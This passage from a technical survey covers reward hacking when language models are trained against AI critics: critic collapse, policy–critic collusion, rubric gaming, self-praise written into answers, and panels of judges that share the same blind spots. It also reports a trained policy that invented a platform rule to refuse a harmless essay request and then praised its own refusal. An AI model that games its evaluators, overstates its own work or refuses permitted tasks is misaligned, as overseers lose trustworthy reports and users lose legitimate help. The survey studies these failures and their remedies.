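| Labelled examples, three votes, smaller penalty (b = 0.1) | 100 | 75.6% |
| Replay added, three votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| Replay added, eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |

The best result is about three points above the starting score. With GPT-OSS-20B as a separate critic, the same model had reached 82.4% after 200 steps. Each change between the safeguarded runs added less than a point on a test of 541 prompts, so it isn't clear which matters most. The safeguarded runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the critic would have stayed accurate for 400 steps. All four used labelled examples, so they can't show whether replay, voting and the penalty would work without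 such an anchor.

### Critics trained to agree

Labels for a critic are expensive, so some methods reward it for agreeing with other outputs of the same model. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, trained a single model in three roles. It writes questions about long documents along with reference answers, tries to answer the questions, and judges whether each answer means the same as the reference. The critic gives eight verdicts on each answer, and each verdict earns

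verdict reward = 1 if it matches the majority of the eight, or 0 otherwise

A critic that labels every output correct, or every output wrong, always matches its own majority and so earns the full reward. In less extreme cases, the reward still favours consistency over accuracy. If six of the eight verdicts are yes, the two dissenting verdicts each get an advantage of about −1.73, and training makes them less likely even if they were right.

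SPELL checks the critic against a rule that tests whether the reference answer appears in the output. To train the critic, it keeps the cases in which the rule and the critic's majority vote agree, and only a limited sample of those in which they conflict. The rule constrains the policy's reward less, because an answer counts as correct if either the rule or the vote accepts it. SPELL allows this because a correct answer in different words would fail the rule. The vote can therefore override the rule only by accepting an answer that the rule rejects.

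The reward for writing questions discourages leniency because it is highest when the critic accepts half the answers to a question and zero when it accepts them all. Yang and colleagues report that, with these restraints, all 12 models they trained improved their average scores on six long-document benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 26.7 to 40.6. A reward that permits collapse therefore doesn't make it inevitable if other parts of the training counteract it.

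Rewarding agreement can also fail when there is no written critique. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) explains that when a model is rewarded for giving its own most common answer, its answers become more alike and the reward becomes less informative. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small Qwen model learning mathematics, where the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during training.

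They address this by adding a critic that reads the reasoning. The most common answer still serves as a provisional label, and the critic learns to approve solutions that reach it and reject the rest. But when they used these labels in an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, the critic began to reject everything, and its true-positive rate fell almost to zero. The policy's accuracy after revision dropped from about 45% to nearly zero, and its first attempts soon got much worse too.

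If 70% of a critic's training examples are labelled "wrong", it can get 70% of the reward by rejecting every solution without reading it. Pan and colleagues add that solutions reaching the common answer tend to resemble one another, while the others vary widely, so the critic learns much more about what wrong solutions look like. CoVerRL therefore trains the critic on equal numbers of solutions labelled correct and wrong, so that always giving the same verdict gets only half the reward. The critic didn't collapse under this design, but the comparison also replaced PPO with GRPO, so it doesn't show that balancing the examples was enough to prevent collapse.

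The balanced critic also filters provisional labels. If it rejects most of the solutions it samples for the common answer, training skips the question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong solutions that the critic caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of right ones. Although the critic still accepted about half of the wrong solutions, this was enough to keep more than 90% of the rewards correct. The model's final accuracy averaged 38.7% on four tests, compared with 33.0% when it learned from the common answer alone.

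A critic can keep giving verdicts but stop explaining them. When Pan and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its average response shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps. Its critiques became bare statements such as "The answer is correct", and its verdicts were much less accurate than with reasoning.

### Making the critic's job easier

Checking a critic against real test results doesn't entirely prevent collusion, because the critic can also get more reward when its task becomes easier. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. They ran the programs against tests, so the critic couldn't gain by approving a program that failed. But they warn that in a naive version of this training, the two roles "collude" to raise the reward without becoming more capable.

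In the simplest version, the critic gives each program a score between 0 and 1 and earns

critic reward = 1 − |score − test result|

averaged over the two programs, with a test result of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A critic that scores every program 0.5 is guaranteed half the reward, but its scores say nothing about which program is better. Singh and colleagues found that the critic learned to do this, and they explain it as a way of never being badly wrong. The formula gives only part of the reason. A critic that is 70% sure a program works can expect 0.7 by scoring it 1, so it would do better to commit. The middle score costs nothing only when the critic can't tell the programs apart, which may be common early in training. The remedy is to pay nothing unless the score is within 0.2 of the test result, so that a score of 0.5 never earns anything.

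In the other failure, the policy writes empty or obviously broken programs. When the model can't solve a problem, its reward as a policy is 0 whether it makes a serious attempt or submits an empty file. But its reward as a critic is higher with the empty file, which is much easier to judge than a plausible but wrong program. Singh and colleagues therefore train the critic only on pairs that include at least one working program. This removes the gain from empty files, but the critic is then never trained on pairs in which both programs are wrong, which are common on hard problems.

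With both remedies in place, the model's first-attempt success rate on three coding benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs, even though half of each problem's training samples went to judging. Joint training can therefore help the policy when the critic's reward doesn't favour easy cases.

A critic that writes its own tests can make its job easier by writing tests that any answer would pass. In *Sci-CoE* by He, Feng and colleagues (2026), a model answers science questions and also writes checks for the answers, such as recalculating a result backwards. A fixed 235-billion-parameter model then applies every check to every answer. Training begins with a few thousand labelled questions and continues on unlabelled ones, where an answer's reward is the share of checks that it passes. Answers that pass at least 80% of the checks count as right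 for the purpose of training the check-writer:

check reward = ± share of the other answers that the check rejects

The sign is positive if the check accepts every answer that counts as right, and negative if it rejects even one. This rule penalises demanding checks. Suppose eight answers count as right, and a demanding check accepts each with 90% probability. If its errors are independent, it has only a 43% chance of accepting all eight. If it also rejects 60% of the other answers, its average reward is 0.6 × (0.43 − 0.57), or about −0.08. A check that only tests whether the answer is in the right format accepts everything and earns a higher reward of 0.

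When He and colleagues used agreement alone as the reward on unlabelled questions, the model kept writing near-identical, simplistic checks, many of them about format. Once every answer passes every check, the policy learns nothing, even though the model applying the checks never changes.

To keep the checks varied, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then gave extra reward to checks that were close to the average, to discourage wandering off topic, but lay in different directions from it, to discourage repetition. The checks became more varied, though checks that differ in meaning may still miss the same mistakes. The policy improved only slightly. Qwen3-8B averaged 43.94% on three science benchmarks before training, 44.41% after training with agreement alone, and 44.96% with the extra rewards.

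The labelled questions mattered at least as much. When He and colleagues skipped them and used agreement alone, the average was 43.49%, slightly below the untrained model's. The average also fell, to 42.74%, when the policy applied its own checks instead of leaving that to the fixed model. This could be a sign of collusion, but the fixed model did no better when it judged the answers without written checks (42.50%), so poor judgement could explain both results.

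### Removing the shared weights, or the standard

Separate weights remove gradient coupling, but two models can still make the same mistakes. He and colleagues show how much this matters with a formula for the variance of an average of M judgements:

variance = e × (1 − e) ÷ M × [1 + (M − 1) × r]

Here e is the error rate of each judgement, and r is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 20%, a single judgement has a variance of 0.16. Averaging eight independent judgements reduces the variance to 0.02. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight reduces it only to 0.09, slightly worse than averaging two independent judgements. The same limit applies to the repeated votes that Dash and colleagues used, since they all come from one model.

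*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) addresses both causes by training several models together, each rewarded by the others. The models share no weights, and differences in their families, sizes and the wording of their training questions make their errors less alike. More variety improved reasoning and reduced collapse. The models improved by an average of 3.0% to 8.6% across seven text benchmarks without any correct answers to learn from. However, all the models could still share a misconception, which their agreement would then reinforce.

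At the other extreme, a model can judge itself with no task standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let Qwen3.5-2B choose its own reward. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself or about moral dilemmas. After each answer, it had to name a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong also told the model, when asking for the number, that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. GRPO used the number as the reward for the answer. The reply containing the number was rewarded only for being valid, so training never directly rewarded the model for giving itself high numbers.

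All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended differently. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, one became a loyal supporter of "the Party", and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to include praise in its answer: "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." Since the model chose its own reward after reading its answer, such praise could raise the reward without changing how the model rated other answers.

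Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models also tended to answer "yes" to any question, which makes their claims to have feelings hard to interpret. Because most of the prompts have no correct answer, the runs can't show whether quality fell. They do show that chance differences between runs can determine what a model learns to reward when there is no outside standard.

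## What happens when a policy learns the format of the critique?

When a policy learns the format of the critique, the critic rates its work more highly even though the work hasn't improved. One of Zhong's models did this by writing "full Band 10/10" into its own answer. *Over-optimisation to the critique format* means learning the surface features that critiques or rubrics reward instead of the quality those features are meant to indicate. Unlike always-yes collapse, it doesn't require the critic to change. A frozen critic with a sensible rubric is enough, as long as some feature it credits is easier to produce than good work.

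The problem can appear in the critiques if training rewards the critic for something countable. It can also appear in the policy's answers, which come to fit the rubric more closely than they fit the task. It can also develop within a single conversation, without any change to the weights.

### Critiques that pad and repeat

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained critics to compare two answers and pick the better one. With only two options, a critic can pick the right one for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer that people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

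The researchers therefore wanted to reward the reasons as well as the verdict. Asking another model whether a critique was sound worked poorly: on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini gave the right label only 49% of the time. It reached 86% when it instead compared the critique's main points with those a person had made about the same answers. There are three common ways to turn such a comparison into a number:

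recall = share of the person's points that the critic also makes

precision = share of the critic's points that match one of the person's

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The first version rewarded recall, and the critics learned to produce far too many objections. Recall never falls when a critic adds a point, so the safest policy is to object to everything. Benchmark results fell even as training reward rose.

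Switching to F1 penalises padding. Suppose a person found two faults. A critic that names one of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67, while one that lists ten objections, including both faults, has an F1 of 0.33. The reward required a score above 0.5, so only the first critic would earn it.

With longer training, the critics learned to exploit F1 too. They repeated the same objection many times, and their responses became very long. The similarity reward rose, probably because each copy counted as another match, while the reward for correct verdicts fell. In this example, a critique with one correct objection and three mistaken ones has an F1 of 0.33. If the correct one appears nine times and every copy counts, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6. To counter this, the researchers told the model that measured the overlap to check for repeated arguments first.

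Rewarding only the verdict doesn't keep critiques informative either. A critic trained that way used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs on a validation set, compared with 4,436 for the critic that also learned from human critiques. It favoured words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other critic more often used "incorrect" or "unusable". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, cite studies of a related problem, in which models that learned from step-by-step scores padded their mathematics with correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right.

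### Credit for requirements the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress is undeserved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a critic marked as met. Some runs used a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

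A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel played no part in training. Using different model families makes the panel less likely to share the critic's blind spots, but doesn't rule it out. The panel's agreement with human experts was within the range found among human graders.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the critic had just started to credit:

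exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak critic, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit the policy gained in each interval was credit that no panel member would have given. With the strong critic, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it.

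These rates are much higher than the critic's error rate on answers from the untrained policy, where GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. But the rates aren't directly comparable, because the critic had rejected all of the newly credited criteria 25 steps earlier. Part of the increase may also come from how the rate is calculated. Once real improvement slows, the critic's chance errors make up a larger share of new credits, even if the policy isn't exploiting the critic.

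However, an outside test suggests that the policy did get worse. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong critic was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain the 53,447 undeserved credits and grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the critic accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one that gave a drug's dose but not its main side effect. In 35%, the critic credited something that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of a specific claim. The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both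 and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more of the vague, on-topic text that critics tend to over-credit, rather than finding new ways to exploit them.

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They had it answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric:

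self-internalisation gap = average log p(answer | question) − average log p(answer | question and rubric)

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write when shown it. In the runs with the weak critic, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed. In every run, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Under the weak critic, the training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, so it did not indicate when the panel's scores had peaked.

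### What the rubric leaves out

A critic can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To separate this problem from critic error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong critic, judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

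On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A dislike of long answers could explain some of the panel's preference for the original model, but it could not explain the drop in factual correctness.

The weighting of the rubrics may be a cause. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers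 trained each configuration only once. Changing the weights and retraining would test the explanation directly.

### Nine out of ten, and wrong

This can happen even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the coding agent's repair of the bill function has to meet a rubric with ten equally weighted items. One requires the diners' charges to add up to the bill. Five cover lesser requirements, such as rejecting a bill with no diners. The last four are stylistic: a summary at the top, a heading for each requirement, a comment on every function, and a sentence about testing.

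A plain attempt fixes the missing cent and meets the five lesser requirements but ignores style, so it scores 0.6. A polished attempt doesn't fix the missing cent but meets every other requirement, so it scores 0.9. If a group of eight contains four of each, GRPO gives the polished attempts an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1, so training makes the correct repair less likely.

Once every attempt is polished but wrong, all eight score 0.9 and the policy stops learning. A polished attempt that also fixed the bug would score 1.0, but if such attempts are rare, most groups won't contain one.

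Giving the crucial item more weight than the four stylistic items combined would reverse the ranking. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, build such a priority into the reward. They divide a rubric into hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which the critic scores from 0 to 100:

reward = number of hard rules met + sum of principle scores ÷ (101 × number of principles)

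The second term is always below 1, so a high style score can't outweigh a broken rule. If the six requirements about the function are hard rules and the four stylistic items are principles, the plain attempt scores 6 and the polished one at most 5.99. GRPO rescales even that small difference, so the plain attempts now get the +1.

The rescaling also limits the effect of the priority. If all eight attempts leave the cent unpaid and meet the same other rules, they differ only in style, and GRPO enlarges those differences to full size. Much of the policy's training can therefore still go toward presentation while it cannot solve the problem.

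### Answers that praise themselves

Some policies learn to write the critic's verdict into their answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a policy that learns to predict what a terminal, website or other environment will return after an agent acts. A language-model critic scored the predictions for qualities such as factuality and realism. The policy began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and echo key terms from the critic's instructions.

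The team responded by taking a tenth of the reward from a program that checks some predictions exactly. They instructed the critic to require an exact match wherever the environment's output is predictable, so praise earns no reward there. The system also extracts the prediction from the surrounding text, so the critic doesn't see any self-praise in the policy's reasoning.

Liu and Wang saw the same behaviour when they trained a policy against a critic that compares responses in pairs. The policy began claiming that its responses complied, and its IFEval score fell below the base model's. The critic had been the most accurate of its type at picking the preferred response on a fixed test, but this did not prevent the problem. Liu and Wang propose a critic that can run a program to check requirements such as word limits, so that claims of compliance don't affect the result of those checks.

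In ordinary training, a critic has many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal critic's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second critic detected a chosen feature. They could then see when the score and the bonus diverged. For each feature, they also calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

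| Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Score on a strict instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A set output structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The untrained model scored 31.7, so each bias turned a small gain into a loss. The policy learned a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it, and runs on medical questions showed broadly the same pattern. Training probably reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared last and did the most harm, so a short trial run could easily have missed it.

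A fourth bias, toward phrases that bless the reader, had no effect in the instruction-following runs. The researchers think such phrases were too rare there for the policy to learn to exploit the bonus.

The choice of test also matters. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that test would have picked the wrong model.

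### Rubrics that the policy writes for itself

If a policy writes its own rubric, it can make the items easy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, had a model write a rubric before each answer and rewarded it for meeting both that rubric and a reference rubric that it couldn't see. They foresaw that the model might write a few trivial criteria, so they added a format reward:

format reward = 1 − |number of criteria − 10| ÷ 5, with a minimum of 0

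The reward is zero if the program can't parse the output. Removing the part of the reward that counts criteria shrank the average rubric on a set of open-ended tasks from 8.3 criteria to 4.5. The remaining criteria were broad ones that merged several requirements, and the answers met 45.6% of experts' criteria instead of 50.1%. Merging requirements also loses some of the partial credit that a checklist gives. On two tests with explicit instructions, removing the count changed the score by only about one point, up on one test and down on the other.

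A version rewarded only for meeting its own rubrics still became better at following instructions. Its average score rose from 53.2% to 57.2%, about as much as with the reference rubrics alone. But its rubrics became less useful for judging answers. A separate critic using them was right 68.1% of the time, down from 71.7% before this training. Training on the reference rubrics instead raised the figure to 74.6%. A self-written rubric can therefore still guide the policy's answers while becoming a worse measure of their quality.

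### Essays that only their judge admires

Scores can also drift from quality without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as author and judge. The judge gave written advice and scored the essay from 1 to 10, overall and for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people scored each version with the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

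With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation, the most clear-cut item. On the other items, human scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a fresh context, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 therefore overrated the rewritten essays only when its context included the earlier conversation. They suggest that the author and judge settle on the same misreading of the rubric because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model would be expected to misread the rubric in a fresh context too. The history of advice and revision must also contribute.

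To test the effect of this history, the study varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Sharing the same context therefore seemed to matter more than having a long one. However, with only 23 essays in each setting, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap.

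GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to establish a trend with model size, and both are far behind current ones. Khullar and colleagues later tested newer models and also found that a judge is more lenient in the conversation that produced the work. They tested single judgements rather than repeated rewriting, so their results don't replicate the fall in human scores.

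An exploit like this normally affects one piece of work, but it spreads to other work if the system stores it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt optimiser that wrote its judge's preferred vocabulary into a reusable prompt.

### When a format reward helps

Format rewards are useful, especially early in training. If a program can't find the verdict in a critique, it can't reward the critique, and the model learns nothing from it. In Yu and colleagues' first trials, about 20% of the base model's outputs broke the required format. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 well-formed examples so that reinforcement learning wouldn't waste steps on layout. Shao and colleagues' proof critic likewise received no reward unless its format was right.

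Checking that the output can be parsed is fairly safe because a program can fully determine whether it passes. Once every attempt passes, the check no longer affects the advantages, and the pressure on format ends. If a critic scores outputs more highly for headings, detail or confidence, the pressure has no such limit, and the policy can keep adding more of them to raise its score.

One way to tell whether a critique's structure is useful or empty is to have someone revise an answer from it. Wang and colleagues, who trained a critic on human critiques, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite answers by making only the changes the critiques called for. On a programming test, 87.2% of the rewritten answers were right with their critic, compared with 82.3% with a critic trained on verdicts alone. Swapping critiques between drafts tests whether they are specific to the draft. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned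 Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the swap removed the critic's advantage, so its critiques weren't generic.

A second judge can check whether an answer contains evidence for the credit it received. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training critic passes but a stronger judge rejects. *OPD Before RL* (2026) requires its judge to quote the lines that meet each criterion about content. In that study, the policy's answers increasingly included claims of satisfying the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. After 600 training steps, all eight responses got full marks in 41% of groups, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between responses in those groups.

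Requiring the judge to quote lines of the derivation exposes an empty claim that the derivation is complete, because that claim isn't a line of the derivation. The requirement helps much less against errors with convincing content, which *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines, because the judge can find plenty to quote.

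## Do stronger critics or panels of critics help?

A developer who distrusts a model's judgments of its own work can use a larger critic, a critic from another company, or several critics that vote. These changes often help less than expected, because different models tend to accept the same convincing mistakes. Having the critic solve the problem before it judges can help much more, but only if the critic can solve it.

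### Wrong answers that look right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only their own verdicts. The model answered each training question four times and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used DPO to make the accepted kind more likely. After two rounds, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 new questions against an answer key that neither policy nor critic had seen.

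Zhou deliberately weakened the policy by turning off its extended reasoning and requiring a fixed answer format. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the critic accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

The critic's weights changed along with the policy's, but the critic becoming more lenient can't be the whole explanation. On a sample of 128 questions, the original critic accepted 65% of the original policy's wrong answers and 89% of the trained policy's. The policy had learned to write tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou based the preferences on the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

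### How wide the gap can get

The acceptance rate follows the same formula as the mean reward from a yes-or-no critic. Subtracting accuracy from it gives the amount by which the critic overstates the policy's success. If the *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that the critic rejects, then

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

In one of Zhou's runs, the policy ended with about 20% of its answers right, and the critic accepted 91% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of the right ones. The gap between the critic's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy was about 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.035, or 72 percentage points. This gap is largest when the critic accepts every answer, and it then equals 1 − accuracy. The maximum is 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

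When the Qwen models could reason at length, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where accuracy was 89%, the critic accepted slightly fewer answers than were right. But a critic can be poor even when the gap is small. In one run with reasoning, the policy was right 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points, but the critic accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

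Low accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gap either. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its gap grew less. In three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed flat, but acceptance didn't rise in the other two.

All these models are small, and current models rarely fail at school mathematics. But an agent working near the limit of its ability does have low accuracy. In a test closer to that situation, Zhou let a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reason freely while it wrote programs, about 30% of which worked. Choosing the attempt the critic rated highest out of 16, instead of taking a single attempt, widened the gap from 20 points to 59 but raised the success rate only from 27% to 29%.

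### Larger critics and other families

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to critics not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each critic accepted in one run.

| Critic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model as the policy | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
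| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every critic became easier to fool, so the policy had found more than a quirk in its own verdicts. In the run with the mildest result, the unanimous panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, and it also rejected about 36% of the right answers. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

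Larger critics did somewhat better here, and a policy trained directly against them also takes longer to exploit them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 policies on the same kind of problems against separate, frozen critics. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen critic ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, a 3-billion one 86%, and a 7-billion one 47%. Across model families, larger critics were not always more robust. Llama's 8-billion-parameter critic accepted 76%, and the 7-billion-parameter critic from OLMo-2, another open family, accepted 89%.

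The best critic in this group, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, limited the damage but did not improve the policy. Accuracy on new problems was the same after 150 steps as at the start. Rewards from the answer key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by about five points, so the critic was the reason that policy did not improve. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the answer key, which suggests that the training was too short or otherwise unsuitable for it.

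Wang found less overlap between critics than Zhou did. Mistakes that fooled the smallest Qwen critic rarely fooled a Llama critic, but mistakes that fooled the larger Qwen critics sometimes did. Using a critic from another model family may therefore help, depending on what the policy has learned to exploit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that stronger models are worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking solutions from other families. In *RubricRefine* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, a GPT-4.1 policy succeeded 86.1% of the time with a Claude critic and 85.2% with a GPT-4.1 critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

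Wang's critics answered yes or no without reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared critics with and without reasoning on open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3 critics to imitate the scores of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then trained policies against the critics and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' outputs. With critics that didn't reason, the grades eventually fell, and using larger critics only delayed the fall. With reasoning critics, the grades kept rising.

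When the researchers read the outputs of one high-scoring policy, they found that it had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it claimed that a platform rule banned such essays, invented the text of the rule, and praised its own refusal. The refusal fooled both the critic used in training and GPT-OSS-120B. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. So training against a stronger critic can push a policy towards outputs that fool even stronger critics, including the one a developer uses to check the result.

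### Why extra votes add so little

Zhou explains why panels fail by assuming that answers vary in plausibility and that each critic is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing. Each of three critics accepts a clumsy one 10% of the time and a convincing one 90% of the time, so each has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. But they would all accept a convincing one about 73% of the time, so the panel's false-positive rate is about 36%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel's rate rises to about 73%.

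Zhou proves more generally that no voting rule can reliably reject answers that every critic is almost certain to accept, provided that an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that plausibility is a single scale shared by all the critics, and that their verdicts on equally plausible answers are independent. If the critics tended to err together for other reasons too, requiring them all to accept an answer would protect even less against wrong ones. The proof doesn't show how many wrong answers are that convincing, and it doesn't cover critics that rely on something other than plausibility.

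Zhou's measurements fit the argument. All three critics accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the training reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Averaging scores has the same weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding critics to the average cancels their individual errors but leaves any bias they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a reward averaged over four models was smoother than one model's reward but still kept rising after accuracy on GSM8K started to fall.

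A panel of critics can add less than its size suggests, even when no policy is training against it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula for averaged judgements, the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent critics, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

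The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent critics with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Giving better critics more weight closed at most 11% of this gap, even when the weights were set using the correct answers. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

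### Answering before judging

A critic that can solve a problem may still approve a wrong solution to it. Zhou prompted Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself and reject any answer it was unsure of, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the critic to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing it with the policy's answer, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. With this *commit-first* rule, the critic accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding that answer until the critic had finished worked about as well. On the full test, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

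Matching works because a critic can approve a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. If it solves the problem independently, its errors have a ceiling, which Zhou calls the *independence bound*:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − critic's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B alone could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7%. The measured rate was even lower because two models that are both wrong often give different answers. The critic that Zhou merely told to recompute had a false-positive rate far above 7%, so the answer it had been shown must have influenced its verdict.

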